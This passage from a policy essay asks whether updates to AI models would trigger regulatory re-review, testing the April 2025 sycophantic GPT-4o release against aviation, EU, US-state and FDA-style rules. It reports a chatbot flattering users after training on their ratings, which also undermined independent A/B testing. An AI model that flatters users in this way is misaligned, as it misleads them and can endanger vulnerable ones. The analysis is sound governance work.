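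The same researchers also tested models for detecting collapsed lungs. When they moved a model to a new hospital, its score fell by as much as 0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining on the new hospital's images recovered up to 0.23, but made the model significantly worse at the original hospital. That update would have passed if it had been tested only at the new site, so the protocol should include the original test set.

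A chatbot's developer could write a similar plan. It might permit retraining on fresh data with the same reward signals, name the evaluations and margins, and require comparing every version with the last fully assessed one. Adding a reward signal or a tool would require a new review. The developer would have to decide all this before it had a finished update it wanted to release. A permission as broad as "improvements to personality" would defeat the plan's purpose.

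### The April 2025 update under these rules

Most of these rules did not exist when OpenAI released its sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The table applies them to that release anyway, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Trigger | Would the update have met it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA: significant change | Arguably, because it undermined an assumption about testing | In force for aircraft |
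| EU: one third of original computing power | No, because OpenAI was updating its own model | Non-binding guidance, now backed by enforcement |
| EU Code: justification materially undermined | Probably not before release, arguably afterwards | Voluntary |
| EU: substantial modification | Only if ChatGPT had been a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 |
| California: "substantially modified" | Unlikely on OpenAI's own view of the update | In force |
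| New York: RAISE Act | Unlikely, for similar reasons | Applies from January 2027 |
| Company frameworks: greater capability | No | Voluntary, but California can enforce published frameworks |
| FDA-style advance plan | Yes, if the plan had fixed the reward signals | In force for medical devices only |

The aviation entry depends on treating methods of compliance as assumptions, as the FAA's guidance does. Because the model was trained on users' ratings, the A/B test was no longer an independent check, so a strict reviewer could have called the update a significant change.

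Under the EU Code, much would have depended on which risks OpenAI had identified. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code defines harmful manipulation as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or important decision-makers, which does not fit a chatbot that praises everyone's ideas. But signatories must also look for further risks using a longer list that includes public mental health. If OpenAI had identified a mental health risk and argued that its model handled vulnerable users safely, the update would have undermined that argument.

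OpenAI would still have needed reasonable grounds to believe this before the release. Its expert testers' concerns might have been enough, had the company not overridden them. After release, the Code's incident rules would have been clearer. A signatory must report serious harm to a person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within 10 days.

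According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model, so an update released today to a model from early 2025 would seem to keep the August 2027 deadline, however much it changed the model's behaviour.
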